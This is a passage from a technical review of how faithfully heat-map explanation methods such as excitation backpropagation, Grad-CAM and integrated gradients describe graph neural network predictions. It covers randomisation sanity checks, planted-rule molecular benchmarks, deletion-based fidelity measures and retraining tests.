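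Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those in another group of equal size. If the large activations make a positive contribution to a unit with random weights, the chance that the small ones contribute at least as much is about 3%. High-scoring regions can therefore keep their high scores under random weights even if the explanation method is not faulty.

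Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects the map at all. They object to using the size of the change to choose between methods that pass. Their argument weakens the part of the case against EB that depends on maps looking similar after randomisation. It does not apply to Sixt and colleagues' comparison of two classes, which used a trained network without randomisation. The network gave the classes different scores, and maps that hardly differ between them cannot explain the difference in scores.

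The outcome of such a test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used constructed images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this modified test. In ordinary images, the object that determines the label is often also the most prominent, so maps from trained and random networks may both highlight it, but for different reasons. A test on molecules would need irrelevant atoms whose features are as prominent as those of the relevant ones.

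### Maps of the information used

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) interpret the maps differently in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that the z+ rule, guided backpropagation and related methods show which information in the input the network used, but do not score each input's importance.

Zheng and colleagues start from the fact that a ReLU unit is active only if its weights point to some extent in the same direction as the input. Discarding negative terms while propagating back to the input leaves a sum of such weights, which tends to resemble the input. They prove that for a network with one hidden layer and enough random units, the result is approximately the input. The map therefore hardly changes when one set of random weights replaces another. In a trained VGG-16, the resemblance was weaker. The maps lost background details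 such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of the main object.

The proof applies only loosely to EB. Zheng and colleagues treat the normalisation in the z+ rule as a constant that cancels out when the final map is normalised, but the rule divides by a different sum at every unit.

They also tested their theory against the two earlier explanations. To challenge Sixt and colleagues, they removed most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, keeping, for example, only 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer. The maps lost much of their content, which shows that some changes to the top layers do affect them. This result is weaker evidence against the theorem, because the theorem excludes matrices that have zero columns or columns with nothing in common, and matrices with so few remaining weights may have either.

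To challenge Binder and colleagues, they started the backward pass from either the largest 10% or the smallest 10% of a layer's non-zero activations. When they started from high layers, both choices produced the same map, so large activations cannot be the whole explanation. But Sixt and colleagues would also predict this result, since after multiplying by enough non-negative matrices, the map no longer depends on the starting vector.

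If Zheng and colleagues are right, an EB map can still help to show what kind of information reached the active units. For a molecule, it might show that the network responded to the ring and not to a side chain. It would not show whether the ring counted for "toxic" or for "non-toxic", even though EB's class-specific starting point was meant to show this. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the highlighted information was enough to reproduce a network's decisions, but they used guided backpropagation, not the z+ rule.

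### Randomisation tests on graph networks

Apparently no one has published a randomisation test of EB or Grad-CAM on a graph network, though tests of other methods exist. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) notes that the original test did not address graphs, and applies one to its own method, which searches for a small subgraph that explains a node's class. The test changed the last layer of a two-layer GCN by varying amounts. The chosen subgraph stayed mostly the same while the predicted class did, and changed more once the prediction changed. Requiring the explanation to change with the prediction is more sensible than requiring the largest possible change, because there is little reason for an explanation to change if the network's behaviour has not.

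In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) tested integrated gradients and gradient times input on a graph network that forecasts the weather. They randomised all the weights at once, using five random seeds, and compared the trained network's maps with those of the random networks. As a control, they compared the random networks' maps with one another. The trained network's maps were less similar to the random ones than the random ones were to each other, both for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors.

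Lucatelli and colleagues avoided rank correlation for the maps because each prediction depends on a limited part of the graph. Most scores are therefore close to zero for any set of weights, and their shared ranks would make the maps seem more alike than they are. The same problem would arise when testing EB or Grad-CAM for node classification on large graphs, where most nodes lie outside the receptive field. The control would be especially important for EB, since two random classifiers should already produce similar maps. Comparing each map with the nodes' total activation would show how much the trained classifier added.

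## Later tests of faithfulness on graph models

Since 2019, researchers have tested heat maps of graph networks mainly in two ways. Some plant a known rule in the data and check whether the rule uses the highest-scoring nodes. Others delete the highest-scoring nodes or edges and measure how much the prediction changes. Several of these studies test Grad-CAM, often with a changed formula, but almost none test excitation backpropagation (EB).

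### When the planted answer is the wrong standard

A planted rule can test an explanation only if the network learned that rule. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) analysed common biases in such tests and recommended controlled benchmarks, each built to test a different aspect of an explanation. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of node classification, Faber et al. tested plain gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, so their results don't cover Grad-CAM or EB.

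In one of their benchmarks, the network predicts how far each node is from an infected node. Longa and colleagues used a simplified version in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, with 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. The network predicts whether a node is infected, within two steps of an infected node, or farther away. For a nearby node, any short path from an infected node is a correct explanation. For a distant node, which has no infection to highlight, the correct explanation is every path of up to two steps that leads to the node, because the network would have to check them all to rule out an infection.

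A network can avoid this work by predicting "farther away" whenever it finds no evidence for the other two labels. Longa and colleagues call this laziness and suspect it in several of their tasks. They warn that explanations for such a default class are useless and potentially misleading. A lazy network can still be highly accurate, because the default answer can be right every time.

The planted answer can also be larger than necessary. In another of their tasks, half of 1,000 random graphs contain a three-by-three grid of nodes, and the network has to recognise these graphs. The planted answer is the whole grid, but a single square of four nodes is enough to tell the classes apart. If a network relied on only one square, a map that highlighted those four nodes would be correct but would score lower for leaving out the other five.

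Most of these studies score a map by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen node from the planted answer scores higher than a randomly chosen node outside it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and needs no cut-off, which avoids one of the problems with the 2019 measures. But it is undefined when the planted answer is empty, as it would be for a molecule that is harmless because it contains no toxic group.

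### CAM and Grad-CAM on planted molecular rules

*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reported the first large test of this kind that included CAM and Grad-CAM, but it did not test EB. In some tasks, the networks had to detect a benzene ring, or a combination of groups such as a fluoride and a carbonyl. The study also included a regression task, in which every atom contributes a known amount to a molecule's solubility, and three tasks on single nodes in artificial graphs.

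The molecules came from McCloskey and colleagues, who had balanced them so that every combination of groups was equally common. With two groups, a quarter of the molecules contain both, a quarter neither, and half only one. A network that detected only one group would be right 75% of the time about whether a molecule contained both, no better than one that always answered no. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues trained 195 configurations for each combination of architecture, explanation method and task, and used the most accurate tenth. These networks were all more than 95% accurate, so they must respond to both groups in some way.

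CAM and integrated gradients found the planted atoms most accurately, and their advantage was statistically significant in 90% of pairwise comparisons. CAM did best on GCNs. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommend CAM where the architecture allows it and integrated gradients otherwise. For graphs with only connections and no informative node features, they found Grad-CAM the most accurate.

CAM and Grad-CAM rank atoms identically in networks where average or sum pooling is followed directly by a linear classifier. CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM must therefore come from other architectures or from the treatment of bonds, whose scores Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues divided equally between the two atoms.

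The explanation methods were also run on untrained networks, where their maps located the planted atoms no better than chance on average. This limited form of randomisation test shows that the accuracy came from training, but it compares each map with the planted answer rather than comparing the maps before and after randomisation.

High accuracy still does not prove faithfulness. Because last-layer vectors mix information from neighbouring atoms, CAM might highlight a whole benzene ring and get a perfect accuracy score even if the network used only two or three of its carbons. The mixing that puts CAM's scores on the wrong node in the ring example could therefore raise its accuracy here.

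Low accuracy in a heat map is just as ambiguous. McCloskey and colleagues had already found a network that predicted one of these rules almost perfectly without learning it properly. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that the heat maps became less accurate late in training, even when the networks were not overfitting. Either the explanations deteriorated or the networks began to rely on something other than the planted atoms.

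Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use "faithfulness" in a narrower sense. They corrupted the training data and tested whether the maps became less accurate as the network did. The requirement is sensible, but a method can meet it without describing any single prediction correctly.

### Different formulas under the name Grad-CAM

Unlike the version that Pope and colleagues used, the Grad-CAM in this benchmark does not average the gradients over the nodes or set negative totals to zero, so it is the same method as HiResCAM. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) also tested CAM and Grad-CAM against known atoms, and describes Grad-CAM as the same product of activations and gradients. The formula that Longa and colleagues published also uses each node's own gradient, but it sets negative totals to zero.

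When a network classifies whole graphs using average or sum pooling, the change does not affect the last layer's ranking of positively scored nodes. It matters a great deal when the network classifies single nodes, where averaging can produce the same map for every node.

This probably explains why two studies disagree. Kasanishi and colleagues, who averaged the gradients, found that Grad-CAM was barely better than chance at locating planted house-shaped patterns. Longa and colleagues tested the version without averaging on a similar graph and got AUROC scores of 0.94 to 0.99 with GraphSAGE, an architecture that handles a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. The studies also used different networks and measures, so the formula may not be the only reason. With a GCN, the version without averaging scored only 0.61, 0.30 and 0.32 for the three positions within a house.

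### Twelve explanation methods and eight architectures

In the 2024 version of their comparison, Longa and colleagues applied twelve explanation methods, including CAM and Grad-CAM but not EB, to eight kinds of graph network on six artificial datasets. They kept only networks with a training accuracy of about 95% or more, and explained training examples that the network had classified correctly.

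They measured both agreement with the planted answer, which they call plausibility, and fidelity to the network. For fidelity, they apply 99 different cut-offs to each map. At each cut-off, they compute the predicted probability p of the correct class when the network receives only the highlighted part of the graph, and again when it receives only the rest:

S = average of [ p(whole graph) − p(highlighted part) ]

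C = average of [ p(whole graph) − p(rest) ]

Fidelity = 2 · (1 − S) · C / ( (1 − S) + C )

A good map has a small S, because the highlighted part is enough for the prediction, and a large C, because the rest is not enough. Using many cut-offs avoids the arbitrary threshold used in the 2019 comparison.

The table gives plausibility and then fidelity for a GCN on three tasks. In the first, the graph contains a grid; in the second, a grid and a house; and in the third, a house whose nodes are all green, among other houses with random colours.

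| | Grid | Grid and house | Green house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.57 | 0.93 / 0.82 |
| CAM | 0.84 / 0.57 | 0.23 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.11 |
| Plain gradient, nodes | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.80 / 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients, nodes | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.07 / 0.18 | no usable maps |
| Plain gradient, edges | 0.95 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.24 |
| SubgraphX | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.44 |

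SubgraphX searches for the connected subgraph that contributes most to the prediction. Grad-CAM does well on all three tasks and has the highest plausibility and fidelity of all twelve methods on the green house. These GCNs use average pooling, so the results should also apply to ordinary Grad-CAM.

CAM performed poorly on these networks, but they have at least two fully connected layers after the pooling, so CAM has no single weight per feature to use. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well CAM works on the architecture it was designed for.

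Integrated gradients, which did very well on molecules, did worse than chance on the first two tasks. Nodes in those graphs have no informative features, so the network can only use the connections. Plain gradients for edges did best of the methods in the table on those tasks, but did poorly on the green house task, where the colours of the nodes matter. A method's rank therefore depends heavily on whether the evidence is in the features or the structure.

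Grad-CAM's success also depended on the class. For the same GCN, Grad-CAM's plausibility fell from 0.93 to 0.14 when the house was blue instead of green, and its fidelity fell from 0.82 to 0.12. Longa and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to recognise one colour and predicted the other by default. This may not fully explain the drop, since SubgraphX identified the blue house with a plausibility of 0.79 when applied to the same GCN.

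The results also depended on the network's architecture. For the green house, Grad-CAM's plausibility ranged from 0.42 with a Chebyshev network, which gathers information from more distant nodes in each layer, to 0.93 with the GCN. Across all explanation methods, GCNs were the easiest to explain for whole graphs and graph isomorphism networks (GINs) were the hardest. Longa and colleagues suspect that researchers have developed and tested most of these methods on GCNs, which may favour that architecture.

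In the two tasks on single nodes, Grad-CAM had the highest plausibility of any method when used with its best architecture, but GNNExplainer did better on average. On the infection graph, Grad-CAM's plausibility with a GCN was 1.00 for infected nodes, 0.81 for nearby ones and 0.92 for distant ones. With a GIN, it was 0.49, 0.64 and 0.90.

Two scoring choices could have inflated some methods' results. Longa and colleagues ranked each method using only its best class on each dataset, so Grad-CAM's failure on the blue house did not count against it. They also discarded any map whose highest and lowest scores differed by less than 0.001. A Grad-CAM map left blank because its negative scores were set to zero would therefore have been excluded from the average instead of lowering it.

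Two methods can score well on both plausibility and fidelity and still produce contradictory maps. In a task about counting star-shaped patterns, CAM always gave the centre of a star the highest importance in a GIN, while integrated gradients did the opposite. For graphs with two stars, CAM scored 0.81 for plausibility and 0.73 for fidelity, and integrated gradients scored 0.84 and 0.72. A chemist who wanted to know whether the network had used a central atom or its neighbours would get opposite answers from the two methods.

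### Pathologists' concepts as the standard

Real data usually has no planted rule, so researchers sometimes use expert knowledge instead. Jaume and colleagues compared GraphGrad-CAM with GNNExplainer and a graph version of LRP on their graphs of cell nuclei. They tested whether each method's highest-ranked nuclei differed between types of breast tumour in measurable properties that pathologists use, such as size and shape. Their Grad-CAM uses the same node averaging as Pope and colleagues' version. They did not test EB.

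Comparing an explanation with expert concepts measures how well it fits a pathologist's view of the disease. If a network distinguished tumours by a staining artefact, a map that correctly highlighted the artefact would score badly. Expert concepts are still useful for choosing between explanations that score equally well on a faithfulness test, because doctors can more easily understand and check explanations in those terms.

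### Deletion and damaged graphs

Deletion tests don't need a correct explanation built into the data, because they compare the explanation with the network's own behaviour. But they rely on the assumption that the network's response to a graph with parts removed shows what the network used in the intact graph.

Longa and colleagues found a case where this assumption fails. They trained networks to sort random graphs with stars attached into three classes: one star, two stars, and three or four stars. They then gave the trained networks one, two, three or four separate stars with no random graph. Every network put all four of these graphs in the class for three or four stars. A map that highlighted exactly the planted star in a one-star graph would therefore have failed the test of whether the highlighted part is enough for the prediction.

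These networks use sum pooling because counting requires it, so the pooled features depend on the number of nodes. Keeping only the highlighted part makes the graph much smaller than the ones in training. With average pooling, as in the four-node ring, deleting a node that contributes nothing can raise the class score. In both cases, the test result depends partly on how the network pools its nodes.

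Deleting less at a time would keep the graph closer to the training data, but it would also remove less evidence. If the graph contains several groups that are each sufficient for the prediction, the prediction may not change. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead compare the damage from deleting an explanation with the damage from a random deletion of the same size.

### The 2026 benchmark with random deletions

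Nerini and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on both node and edge predictions in each of five datasets. For each task, they explained 100 predictions from two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks. They generated about two million explanations, many of them repeats to test whether a method always gives the same answer. They did not test Grad-CAM or EB, and no task involved classifying whole graphs.

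Their main measure, pertinence, compares two orders of removal. One removes edges from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and the other removes them at random. If D(k) and R(k) are the network's outputs after k removals in each order, the pertinence is the share of steps at which the explanation does more damage:

Pertinence = (1/K) · (number of steps k from 1 to K with D(k) < R(k))

Nerini and colleagues average this over many random orders. K is the number of removals, at most 100, needed to change the prediction when edges are removed in the explanation's order. At every step, the same number of edges has been removed in the explanation's order as in the random order, so a method can't improve its score by marking more of the graph, as it could in the 2019 comparison.

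Feature values are replaced instead of deleted. The new values come from a typical example with a different prediction, so each value is realistic, though the combination may not be. This avoids creating an atom with no type, which happens when an atom's features are set to zero.

The table gives average pertinence for features and then for edges:

| | Input × Gradient | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |
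|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying nodes | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.61 / 0.68 |
| Predicting a number for a node | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| Classifying edges | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.63 |
| Predicting a number for an edge | 0.78 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.59 |

Input × Gradient and integrated gradients scored highest on features in all four kinds of task. Input × Gradient also needed the fewest feature replacements to change a node's predicted class, averaging 25 compared with 36 for LRP and 50 for the plain gradient. Nerini and colleagues recommend it as the default because integrated gradients took far longer in most tasks for little improvement. GNNExplainer was nearly as good on features in node classification, at 0.90, but close to random on edges, at 0.54.

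The two leading methods, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, nearly tie because they are closely related mathematically. If Integrated Gradients starts from an input of zeros, it averages the gradient over scaled-down copies of the input. In a ReLU GCN without biases, shrinking all input features by the same factor leaves the gradient unchanged, so both methods give the same scores. Biases and attention make them differ, but apparently not by much here.

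Input × Gradient is HiResCAM applied to the input layer, so it is closely related to Grad-CAM. Its success supports multiplying gradients by feature values instead of using gradients alone. That success doesn't show that Grad-CAM would do well, because Grad-CAM normally scores the last layer and averages the gradients.

LRP is the method in this benchmark closest to EB, but its results are hard to apply to EB. Only LRP's z+ rule matches EB. The basic rule would have given the same scores as Input × Gradient in a ReLU network without biases, yet LRP did worse than Input × Gradient in every task and scored only slightly above 0.5 on edge classification. This result counts against EB if the cause was a rule that discards negative contributions, but it may not if the cause was the biases or the attention layers.

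Pertinence also has weaknesses. A tie counts as a failure, so even a good explanation can score below 0.5 when many removals have no effect. The random comparison controls only for the number of edges removed. Some deletions disrupt a GCN's normalisation more than others, so a method could score well partly by finding the edges whose removal makes the graph most unusual.

Nerini and colleagues required every method to score both features and edges, which excluded Grad-CAM because it gives only one number per node. They excluded several other methods designed for graphs for similar reasons, and acknowledge that this biases the comparison. Their software is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily add Grad-CAM or EB and rerun the comparison.

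### Gradient-based edge scores against random edges

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, included explanations in a broader benchmark of how graph models behave under difficult conditions. They used gradients to score the edges within two steps of each test node, and masked the top 10%. They did not test Grad-CAM or EB. Their measure combines the loss of confidence when the top-scoring edges are masked with the stability of the prediction when the other edges are masked, in the same way as the fidelity formula of Longa and colleagues. They then subtracted the result for random edges and multiplied the difference by 100, so a score of zero is no better than choosing edges at random.

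All eight models beat random edges on average over eight datasets. GFT, a model pretrained on several graphs, did so by the largest margin, 31.3, followed by GraphSAGE at 27.2 and GIT, another pretrained model, at 24.3. The other five, including the GCN, had margins of 14 or below. On the citation graph Citeseer, the GCN's margin was 5.4 with a standard deviation of 5.7 over five training runs, so the gradient hardly helped there.

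Guo and colleagues conclude that producing an explanation does not guarantee that it is faithful. They used the same explanation method throughout, so the differences in faithfulness come from the models and how those models interact with the method.

However, a low score does not necessarily mean that the gradients were wrong. In a separate experiment on four datasets, Guo and colleagues deleted half the edges at random, and the graph attention network's accuracy fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. If a network can classify a document almost entirely from its own text, masking any tenth of the edges will barely affect the prediction. Any ranking of the edges, good or bad, will then score about the same as a random one.

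This complicates any similar test of Grad-CAM or EB on citation graphs. Researchers would need to check that the edges affect the network's output before comparing edge scores. This may be easier with molecules, because atom types alone often cannot distinguish one functional group from another.

### Retraining the network on its explanations

Instead of damaging the graph and observing the old network, researchers can train a new network to use only what an explanation highlights. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, did this with eight explanation methods, which apparently did not include Grad-CAM or EB. They turned each method's scores into a typical subgraph and marked its occurrences in the training graphs. During training, they penalised the new network for responding to any other node.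 They then tested it on graphs that differed from the training data, for example in molecular weight. The method's score is the relative improvement over a network trained without explanations:

Score = 100% · (performance with explanations − performance without) / performance without

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal trained 11,200 networks to test the idea that a true cause of the label should remain useful when other properties of the data change. Guidance from the planted or expert-marked answers improved the performance of graph attention networks in every case they tabulated, by as much as 10.6%, but sometimes made GINs perform worse.

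On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, most explanation methods improved performance, but less than the expert-marked atoms did. Input × Gradient lowered performance on two of four splits by molecular weight, although it ranked first in the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues. These results are compatible because the benchmark measures whether a map describes the network, while the retraining test measures whether it identifies what determines the label. A faithful map of a network that relied on a misleading pattern would do well in the first test and badly in the second.

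Converting explanations into subgraphs can also hide differences between methods. In artificial graphs whose label depended on triangles, many methods scored exactly zero because their typical subgraph was a path of three nodes. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the new network trained normally.

### Tests of excitation backpropagation since 2019

Chin and Lee's 2025 comparison on rumour detection appears to be the only published test of EB on graph networks since Pope and colleagues introduced it. Its value is limited because the contrastive EB maps were blank for one of the three networks. No later study seems to have repeated the 2019 comparison of both methods on molecules.

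EB is probably absent from these tests partly because it needs special backward rules and non-negative inputs. Guo and colleagues turn all text into embeddings, and Zhang, Betala and Agarwal describe nodes in artificial graphs by the eigenvectors of a matrix. Embeddings and eigenvectors normally contain negative numbers.

The molecular tasks of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues do not have this problem. Each atom's features are all zeros except for a 1 marking its type, and the data and code are public. A GCN trained on these tasks with average pooling and no biases would meet the conditions of both Grad-CAM and EB. Researchers could then run the direct test that is still missing by removing equal numbers of atoms in the order each method gives and comparing the results with those from random orders.
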